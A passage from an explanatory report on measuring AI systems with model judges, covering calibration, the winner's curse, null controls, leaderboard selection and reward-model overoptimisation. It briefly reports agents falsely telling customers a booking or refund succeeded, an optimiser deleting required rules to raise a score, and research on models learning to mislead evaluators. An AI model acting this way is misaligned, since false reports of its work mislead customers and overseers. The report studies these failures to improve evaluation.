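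A calibration can also mislead when a team carries it over from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded its true lead. The gap between the judge's hit rate and false-pass rate was 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's. When Fiedler calibrated the judge separately for each model, the interval was too wide to be useful, running from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

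Fiedler recommends reporting both rates, the gap between them, and how much that gap differs between the models, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning, but shared calibration can mislead even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's gaps were not clearly different, yet shared calibration still put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The same warning applies when comparing a support assistant before and after months of selection, because the two versions are in effect different models.

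### How often to repeat the labelling

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a routine for deciding when to recalibrate. A team calibrates the judge on one version of its system. For each new version, it collects a few new trusted labels and tests whether the calibrated scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the team recalibrates or stops making claims about how good that version is in absolute terms.

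An experiment tested this on 4,961 prompts with five versions of a system, including one made unhelpful on purpose. The old calibration held for the ordinary new versions but overstated the unhelpful one's score by 0.31, and the test detected this error. Without any correction, 95% confidence intervals around the judge's scores missed the true value in all 50 repeated runs. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the results are stronger evidence about the statistics than about human judgement. A version built to be unhelpful is also easier to detect than one whose score has risen a few points through false passes.

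The judge's accuracy can change when the cases change, even if nobody is optimising against it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this *judge drift* in *PromptOps*. They gave judges streams of 500 turns from online-shop conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of ratings. At intervals, an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to fit the human ratings collected so far.

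In one set-up, the rewritten judge was typically off by 0.37 points before the change, 58% less than a judge with fixed instructions. Just after the change it was off by 0.66 points, about 12% more than the fixed judge, and by the end its error had fallen to 0.52. The rewritten judge regained a lead over the fixed judge in all twelve set-ups, but in most of them the lead was smaller than before the change. Fitting a judge closely to past cases may therefore make it less accurate on new ones.

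In a smaller test, rewriting the instructions whenever the error over the last 20 ratings was too large gave an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for rewriting them on a schedule. These judges got immediate human ratings on every turn, which would be too expensive for a company. The support team could approximate this by labelling a small random batch every month and a larger one before announcing a gain.

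### Combining a few labels with many machine grades

Expert labels are scarce and machine grades are cheap, so it makes sense to use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general way to do this that assumes nothing about how accurate the machine is. For a pass/fail score, it amounts to

estimate = machine's pass rate on a large set + average of (expert label − machine grade) on the labelled set

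where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Say the support company has its judge grade 10,000 recent answers, of which 76% pass, and has experts label another 200 drawn at random from the same stream. If the experts accept 60% of the 200 and the judge 76%, the estimate is 0.76 + (0.60 − 0.76) = 0.60.

The machine grades did not change the estimate here because this sample happened to be typical. Suppose the 200 had included too many easy requests, so that the experts accepted 63% and the judge 79%. The judge's lower rate of 76% on the large set would show that the sample was unusually favourable, and the estimate would still be 0.76 + (0.63 − 0.79) = 0.60. The labels remove the judge's bias, and the machine grades reduce the effect of chance on which answers the experts saw.

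How much noise the extra terms remove depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. If they follow poorly, the extra terms add more noise than they remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the judge's verdicts, using the data to set the weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert labels.

The next table gives the 95% margin of error for each method in the support example, with 200 labels and a very large number of machine grades. The true rate is 60% in both columns.

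| Method (invented example) | Judge at the start (25% false passes) | Judge now (55% false passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.7 | ±15.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.5 | ±7.0 |
| The same, with the best weight | ±5.1 | ±6.2 |

At the start, the weighted method gives as precise an estimate from 200 labels as counting the experts' verdicts would give from about 350. After months of optimisation, that equivalent number falls below 240. The correction formula does worse than counting, even with the original judge, because it has to estimate both rates from the labels and then divide by the difference between them.

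Real judges often don't reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairings, and worked out how many human labels the correction formula would need to match a plain random sample. Only 6 pairings needed fewer labels than the random sample, and on a second benchmark, with images, none did. The calculation favours the judges because it assumes unlimited free machine grades and leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate on.

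High accuracy was a poor guide to a judge's value. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as a plain sample. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges at estimating how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. None beat human labels alone, although the strongest came close, and one judge beat them on an easier benchmark.

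Prediction-powered inference makes assumptions about the sample, though none about the judge's accuracy. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives two of them: the labelled and unlabelled cases must be random draws from the same population, and the machine must not have learned from the labels used to check it. If a company tuned its judge on the 200 labels, the judge would look more accurate on those cases than it is elsewhere, and the method would correct too little.

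Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula still works when the labelled set has a different share of good answers from the set being evaluated, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference generally fails in that case, because it requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets. Optimisation can violate both conditions. With labels from before the trials, prediction-powered inference would put the support assistant at 0.76 + (0.60 − 0.64) = 72%, which is closer than 78.5% but still 12 points too high.

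### Trying to improve the judge

A team that finds a high false-pass rate will naturally try to fix the judge by rewriting its instructions. Wahi did this for six rounds with the judge that rated 54 folders of code from 1 to 5. In each round, the judge rated all the folders, Wahi's system analysed where those ratings differed from the reference ratings, and the instructions were then revised in response.

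| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

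Four rounds of better-written criteria achieved nothing. The only clear gain came in the sixth round, when Wahi kept the criteria the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi's explanation is that when the score comes first, the judge is committed to it and writes reasons to justify it.

The gain is five folders over round 5 and only three over the untouched judge, both measured from single runs. Only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came from people, so most of the table measures agreement between models. Criteria may still matter, but the table shows that a plausible, carefully targeted change can leave a judge no better, and that a team can find this out only by checking against labels.

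Zhou's results also suggest that the order of steps matters. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer while looking at the one under review, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Committing first works only for problems the judge can solve, which rules out much of what a support assistant does, such as issuing refunds.

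Another approach is to write the judge's criteria using labelled cases that it got wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a method that starts with a generic grading guide, or rubric. It shows a model the judge's mistakes alongside the true outcomes and asks for a better rubric. After many revisions, it keeps the version that agrees best with a separate set of labelled cases.

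Quinn and colleagues tested it on recorded runs of customer-service agents for shops and airlines. The trusted labels came from software that checked whether the database ended up in the right state, which is close to what the support company would want. The method used 85 runs to write the rubric and 26 to choose it, leaving 62 for the test. Of those 62, 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge.

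The judge passed 9 of the 52 failed runs (17.3%) with the generic rubric and 6 (11.5%) with the new one. In one of the three runs that made the difference, the booking system had returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge accepted this claim under the generic rubric but failed the run under the new one, which required it to look for evidence in the record.

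False passes fell by a third, from 9 to 6, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as crediting failures about half as often. They report that the two judges' overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.248). The judges disagreed only on the three runs that account for the drop, so the evidence for fewer false passes is no stronger. On a second benchmark, about online shopping, the new rubric passed 22 of 47 failures and the old one passed 23.

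Neither judge would be much use for correcting a score, because each recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs. With the generic rubric, the hit rate of 20% was less than 3 points above the false-pass rate, so if the judge had passed one more of the 62 runs, the corrected success rate would have moved by about 60 points. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right 83.9% of the time, more often than either rubric (77.4% and 72.6%). A team choosing a judge should therefore check the hit rate and the false-pass rate separately, and label enough good and bad outputs to estimate each.

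### When the experts are wrong

All of this treats the experts' labels as the truth, but experts often disagree, as METR's maintainers disagreed with their own projects' earlier decisions. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or that a fixed procedure has resolved their disagreements. The support company could have two people label each answer independently, send their disagreements to a third, and report how often the first two agreed. If they agree on 85% of answers, the company should not expect the judge to agree with either of them much more often than 85% of the time.

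Some disagreement comes from vague instructions, and some from mistakes. *SAGE* (2026) reports both for a judge built for a live search product. Unusual searches exposed gaps in the written policy, and when the judge applied the policy consistently, it exposed errors in labels that experts had carefully curated. The developers therefore use the judge's disagreements to revise the policy and the labels as well as the judge. This is sensible, but a team that rechecks only the disagreements will correct the experts' labels only in the judge's favour. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would find cases where both were wrong.

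Mistakes can also enter the labels after the experts have finished. In Wahi's contract reviews, the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels recorded a clause as acceptable whenever the comment lacked a particular phrase. One agreement was missing required tax clauses, and the reviewer called this a violation, but the software labelled it compliant. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Comparing a few dozen labels with the original comments would probably have caught this.

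Tiredness matters most when it affects one set of answers more than the other. If the experts label all the old answers in the morning and all the new ones late in the afternoon, any loss of care will look like a change in the assistant. Mixing the two sets in random order prevents that. The company can also measure consistency by slipping some of the morning's answers back in at the end of the day and counting how many labels change.

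More labels and fresher experts won't help if the experts miss the same things as the judge. Zhou cites earlier research in which people, like preference models, favoured convincingly written answers over correct ones, and a study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators.

Suppose that in 40 of its 160 unresolved answers, the assistant reports a refund that nobody issued. The judge passes all 40, and the experts accept them too because they read only the request and the answer. The experts will then count 280 of the 400 requests as resolved, or 70%. They will measure a hit rate of 91% and a false-pass rate of 40%, and the formula will correct the score from 76% to 70%. This matches the experts' count but is 10 points above the true rate of 60%. To find the missing refunds, the experts need the payment records and any later messages from the customer, which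 the judge never saw.

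## Working out how much gain chance alone would produce

Expert labels can reveal a judge's bias, but even an unbiased judge's scores contain noise, and picking the highest scores favours those that were raised by luck. A team can work out in advance how large a gain to expect from luck alone.

### The winner's curse

In the invented support example, the assistant starts with a score of 64% on 400 stored requests. If those requests are a random sample of what customers send, the score's *standard error* (the typical size of its chance error) is

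√(0.64 × 0.36 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 points. Suppose the team tests two new versions, each on its own 400 requests, and both would score 64% given unlimited requests. One will still come out ahead. The gap between two such scores averages 1.13 standard errors, or 2.7 points, and the higher score lies half that gap above the middle, so the winner averages 65.4%. With thirty equally good versions, the winner averages about 69%, because the highest of thirty draws from a bell curve lies about 2.04 standard errors above the mean.

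Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. A score chosen at random is as likely to be too low as too high, but the winning score is probably too high, because upward errors make a score more likely to win.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that people confuse. The first is how far the winner's score exceeds the winner's own true value. The second is how far the winner's score exceeds the true value of the best candidate, which may not be the winner. The third is the *regret*, which is the first minus the second and equals what the team loses by not picking the best candidate.

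Choosing a winner and forecasting its performance call for different methods. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the highest score on all the data gave the lowest regret. A team that holds back half its data to get an unbiased estimate of the winner will choose slightly worse. Suppose one version would truly score 67% and the other 64%, and the team has 400 separate requests for each. If it uses all of them to choose, it picks the worse version about 19% of the time. If it chooses on half and estimates on the other half, it picks the worse version about 26% of the time, and its average loss in true score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 points. The increase is modest, but the team can avoid it by choosing on all the data and then discounting the winner's score.

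### How much of a lead to believe

The standard discount is

expected true lead = observed lead × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Both leads are measured from the average candidate. Var(true) is the variance of the candidates' true scores, and Var(noise) is the squared standard error. The formula assumes that true scores and noise follow bell curves and are independent. The fraction is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences, and the team should expect that share of the observed lead to be real.

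Suppose the true scores of the support candidates have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 point, the noise is 2.4 points, and the winner leads by 6. The expected true lead is

6 × 1² / (1² + 2.4²) = 6 / 6.76 ≈ 0.9

The team can estimate the true spread from the scores. If thirty candidates have scores with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, their variance is 6.76. Noise accounts for 5.76 of that, which leaves a variance of 1, or a true spread of 1 point. With only thirty candidates this estimate is rough, and the true spread could easily be anything from 0 to 1.7 points. The expected true lead would then be between 0 and 2 points, at most a third of the lead the team observed.

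Measuring the winner's lead from the average candidate matters when most changes do slight harm. Suppose the thirty candidates average 63%, a point below the current version, and the winner scores 69%. Its expected true score is 63.9%, so the team has probably found nothing better than the current version.

The formula does not include the number of candidates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the discount needs no further correction for selection if each candidate is a different change and the assumed distribution of true effects is right. A further correction is needed if a team tests the same change several times and reports only the tests that succeeded.

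The weakest assumption is that true scores follow a bell curve. If most changes do almost nothing but a few help a lot, a large lead is more likely to be real, and the formula discounts it too heavily. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, checked this on 167 product experiments that the company had repeated on new users. The original estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths on average. Applying the same discount to every estimate reduced the error to 1.121, but shrank the estimates for the real winners too much. A method that discounts large effects less reduced the error to 1.012.

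That method replaces Var(true) with a separate value for each candidate, a quarter of the sum of Var(true) and the squared observed lead. For the support winner, this is (1 + 36) / 4 = 9.25, and the expected true lead becomes

6 × 9.25 / (9.25 + 5.76) ≈ 3.7

The two answers, 0.9 and 3.7, differ only because the methods make different assumptions about how often large improvements occur, and thirty candidates are too few to show which assumption is right. If none of the candidates is really better, even 0.9 is too high. The team would do better to retest the winner on new requests than to argue over how much to discount its measured gain.

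Neither answer corrects for bias. "True" here means the score the judge would give with unlimited requests, so a true lead can still consist entirely of false passes.

### A loop that improves nothing

Most teams test changes one after another in a loop, rather than scoring thirty versions at once. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) works out what such a loop would report if every proposal were exactly as good as the starting version. The loop scores the starting version and then each proposal on a fixed set of tasks, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. The chance errors in the scores are assumed to be independent draws from the same distribution.

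The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the start. The second is accepted only if it has the highest of the three scores so far, which has a chance of 1 in 3. The 99th has to be the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final version has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, while the starting version's score is on average equal to the mean. With 400 tasks and a score of 64%, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the average measured gain is 2.51 × 2.4 ≈ 6 points. In an unbiased measurement on new tasks, the average gain would be zero.

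| Useless proposals scored | Accepted, on average | Average reported gain, 400 tasks | Average reported gain, 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 999 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

These false gains look like real progress because about half of the acceptances come in the first dozen proposals, and later improvements are rarer and smaller. A team could easily conclude that it had made the easy gains and reached the hard ones. The size of the false gain depends on the total number of candidates scored, not the number of rounds, so ten rounds of ten candidates inflate the score as much as a hundred rounds of one. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, and the team can halve it by using four times as many tasks.

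Six points is also only an average. If the starting version's score happens to be low by chance, every later version looks better by comparison. Roughly one useless loop in twenty would show a gain of more than 10 points, and about one in a hundred would show the support assistant's 12-point gain. Scoring the starting version on many more requests would remove much of this variation. Chance does not explain the support assistant's gain, because the judge also passed 76% of 10,000 recent answers, a sample far too large for chance to add 12 points.

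### When errors are not independent

Chen and colleagues call their result a reference point rather than a bound, because real loops break its assumptions. A team normally scores every version on the same tasks, so the versions have some of their error in common. If the 400 stored requests happen to be easy, every version scores higher, and this common error cancels out when the team compares them. If all the errors are identical, the loop accepts no new version.

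Suppose that 216 of the stored requests pass with every version, 104 fail with every version, and 80 are borderline and pass half the time. The average score is still 64%, but only the borderline requests can change the ranking. The chance error from these requests is √(80 × 0.25) ≈ 4.5 passes, or 1.1 points, so 99 useless proposals produce a false gain of 2.8 points instead of 6.

Other departures from the formula's assumptions also change the result. A team that accepts a change only if it raises the score by at least 2 points will accept fewer useless ones. But a team that uses earlier scores on the same tasks to design new candidates may fit the peculiarities of those tasks, which can make the false gain larger than the formula predicts.

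When the assumptions are doubtful, the team can measure the false gain instead of calculating it. Chen and colleagues describe a *null control*, in which the same loop runs with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. The support team would keep the same 400 requests, judge, acceptance rule and 99 proposals, but a script would randomly reassign each batch of scores among the candidates before passing it to the loop. The scores would then be unrelated to the candidates that received them, but the loop would still accept changes and report a gain.

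If some candidates really are better, shuffling overstates the effect of luck, because their high scores stay in the pool and add some real merit to the shuffled loop's gain. The team can avoid this by using useless proposals instead. For example, it could score the unchanged assistant 99 more times, with newly generated answers and new verdicts. These runs use the same 400 requests, so they reproduce the shared luck without anyone having to model it. But they may understate the effect of luck, since different versions of equal quality probably vary more than repeated runs of one version. Harmless edits, such as swapping the order of two unrelated instructions, would be more like real candidates.

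The team needs about a dozen null runs, because a loop whose false gain averages 6 points can easily produce 3 or 9 in a single run. It should compare the gain from its real loop with the whole range of null results, not just their average. If a dozen runs cost too much, it can use a cheaper model for the null loop, although the noise may differ.

Few researchers work out how much gain chance alone would produce. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose developers described their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement should help produce the next. Only 17 (19%) reported a null control. That may be an undercount, because an AI assistant did most of the classifying and the share was higher (28%) in a random sample that people checked.

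The same survey reports direct evidence of lucky winners. Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of the system's best candidates with new random seeds. If luck had played no part in the selection, about half should have scored higher the first time than in the later runs, but 19 did. The developers of another system, MedForge-RSI, fixed their configurations in advance and found that the best single-run result often failed to replicate.

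### Adding up the gains from product experiments

Technology companies encountered the winner's curse on a large scale before AI developers did. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the existing product. It launches the changes that seem to help, and many companies then add up the measured gains to estimate what a product group achieved over the year.

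Say the support company tests 100 changes to its website, none of which has any effect, and measures each with a standard error of half a percentage point. It launches a change if the measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. On average, 2.5 changes pass by luck. Their measured gains average about 1.2 points, so the company adds them up to a total improvement of 2.9 points when the real improvement is zero.

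Tests that are too small exaggerate real effects in the same way. If a change has a true effect of one standard error, the test will show a significant gain only 17% of the time. When it does, the measured gain is on average 2.5 times the true one, because only a lucky overestimate is large enough to be significant.

In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues retested four popular design changes, such as rounded buttons and a purchase button that stays on screen, that people had credited with large gains. They ran eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users each. All eight effects were much smaller than the earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite. Some of the changes may work better in other conditions, but Kohavi and colleagues think it more likely that many of the earlier tests were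 too small. Even their own tests were too small to measure revenue per user, so they relied on substitutes such as clicks and items added to the basket.

A company can check its total with a *holdout group*, a small set of users who receive none of the launches. *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, an article from Statsig, which sells testing software, describes the practice at Facebook. At the start of each half-year, most teams working on the main app set aside 1–5% of users. At the end, they compare those users with everyone else to measure the combined effect of everything the team launched, then release the group and start a new one. This avoids adding up the lucky results that led to the launches, and it captures long-term effects that a short test would miss. The drawbacks are that engineers have to keep the old version working, some users go without improvements for months, and a small group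 gives an imprecise estimate.

Summed gains can exceed what the holdout group shows for reasons other than selection. The changes may interact, so that two changes that each gain 2% gain more or less than 4% together. But Eppo's *A/B Testing*, from another vendor, cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions are rare and tiny, and concludes that they seldom explain a large gap. Gains that fade once users get used to a change could also explain part of the gap.

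### Correcting the total without a holdout group

In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) developed a correction at Airbnb that estimates the bias in the summed effect of launched features. It corrects the total but does not show which individual features were overrated. *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, a statistics blog post responding to an article by Shen, instead recommended estimating all the effects together in one model. Such a model pulls extreme results towards the rest, much as the regression formula does.

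*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, warns that inflated totals can lead a company to give resources to the wrong product groups. It finds that discounted estimates avoid the problem if the company's assumptions about the distribution of true effects are correct. In the results from Meta, where those assumptions were wrong, a uniform discount was better than none but penalised the real winners.

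Splitting the data needs no such assumption. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used this approach at Netflix to compare rules for deciding what to launch. They divide the users in each past experiment into several parts, choose a winner using all but one part, measure that winner on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. The estimates are slightly too low, because a choice made on less data is a little worse than one made on all of it. Using more parts reduces this error. From 123 past experiments, they estimated that a new rule would raise the total gain by about 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

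Chou and colleagues point out that larger experiments reduce the bias from the winner's curse, whereas running more small experiments only makes the biased estimate more precise.

They also warn that a second metric can mislead teams that use it to confirm a gain. Highly engaged users tend to stay with a service longer, so a test group that happens to include more of them will do better on both engagement and retention even if the change did nothing. The support team would have this problem if it checked a judge score that was high by chance against customer ratings for the same 400 requests.

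No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues compared several in a simulation based on a commercial testing platform, where 82% of the variants had no effect. With few variants, splitting the data and swapping the halves gave the least bias, while discounting gave the smallest overall error. With more variants, methods that resample the data improved, and their overall error fell below that of discounting. In a separate set of simulations, leaving the estimate alone worked best when one variant was far better than the rest. Corrections can also make an estimate less precise, which may leave a company unable to tell whether its winner beats the existing product.

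### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Selection can also be hidden. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several variants privately and published only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

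To see how much scores could vary by chance, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can discard its lower scores can exploit ordinary noise. Each of the two intervals was about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average.

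LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible. The highest of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so a boost of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, as expected with more votes per model.

The larger boosts in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are harder to interpret. Its summary of the simulations gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combines luck, which is bias, with the gain from finding variants that really are better, which is part of a benchmark's purpose. The objection is sound, and the regression formula separates the same two effects, but the ranking is still unfair if one company can search through 27 variants and another submits only one.

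Sources disagree about whether everyone had that opportunity. LMArena says that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew of the opportunity.

LMArena also argues that new votes quickly remove the bias. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. New votes do reduce the boost from luck, but if the 3,000 earlier votes still count, another 2,000 would only reduce an 11-point boost to about 6.6 points. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the boost.

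Singh and colleagues wanted private variants limited, for example to three at a time, and every variant's score published permanently. Anyone could then see how many variants the winner had beaten and discount its lead accordingly.

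## Deciding how hard to optimise

In many experiments, the true value rises for a while and then falls as the score keeps climbing. If luck were the only source of error, a higher score would still mean a higher true value on average, and a team could optimise for as long as it liked. Most research on this effect uses reward models, because they let researchers control and measure how hard they optimise.

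### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a number, its reward. The difference between two rewards predicts the choice:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

An answer that leads by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 should win 95%.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement learning* instead updates the language model in many small steps that make high-reward answers more likely.

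*KL divergence* measures how far either method has moved the system's answers from where they started. If *Q* gives the original probability of each answer and *P* the new one, then

KL = sum over all answers of *P* × log(*P* / *Q*)

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. If a system drops half of its possible answers and gives the rest twice as often, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

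Best-of-n has a simple formula. Place every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by its reward rank, so that a single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of *n* lands at position *v* with density *n* × *v*ⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log(*n* × *v*ⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. For those answers log *v* averages −1/*n*, which gives

KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

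Ten answers give a KL of 1.4, a hundred give 3.6 and a thousand give 5.9. The true KL can be lower if the model often repeats the same answer, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound.

### An experiment with a "gold" model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, because tracking the true objective with human labels would have been very expensive. They treated the gold model's preferences as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

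The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For example, one prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and it had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered at much larger *n*, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve.

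Larger proxies could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model made less difference than Gao, Schulman and Hilton had expected. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

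### Where the peak lies

The curves are simplest in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. With *R* for the gain in gold score, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted

best-of-n: *R* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counts against it. Both depend on the method and the proxy, so best-of-n and reinforcement learning have different values of α and β.

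The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so

peak at *d* = α / 2β, with a gain of α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so

peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × *d*

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Solving log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 6.25 gives *n* ≈ 1,400.

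| Answers per prompt (illustration) | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence takes about 61 answers per prompt instead of 1,400 and still gives 91% of the maximum gain. Going past the peak wastes computing long before it does much damage, since 60,000 answers are only slightly worse than 100. The gain would return to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more gently, reaching zero at about 7.4 times its peak's KL divergence.

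Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. They had less success predicting the proxy score, which is the only score a team normally sees.

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In this experiment, the penalty worked like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller KL divergence. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but didn't improve the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and real performance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

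### What more labels can buy

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but the 2022 experiment gave no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule in which the attainable gain grows roughly like √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget. The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit, so raising only the larger one doesn't increase the gain.

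They prove this in a simplified model, in which the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The gain over an uninformed choice is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The proof derives a separate limit for each resource. The starting system has no information about the rewards, so it gains nothing on average. A standard inequality limits the gain of any system within *K* of the starting system to *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive *t*. This limit is lowest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

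The second ceiling comes from counting answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside this set gains nothing on average. A system can do no better than picking the best of the 2*pM* answers, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this ceiling, so the ceiling is too high by at most that factor.

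To test the dependence on *M*, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they found the *n* at which each proxy produced the highest gold score. A straight line in √log *M* explained 97 to 99% of the variation in those peaks when the labels were free of errors, and about 95 to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

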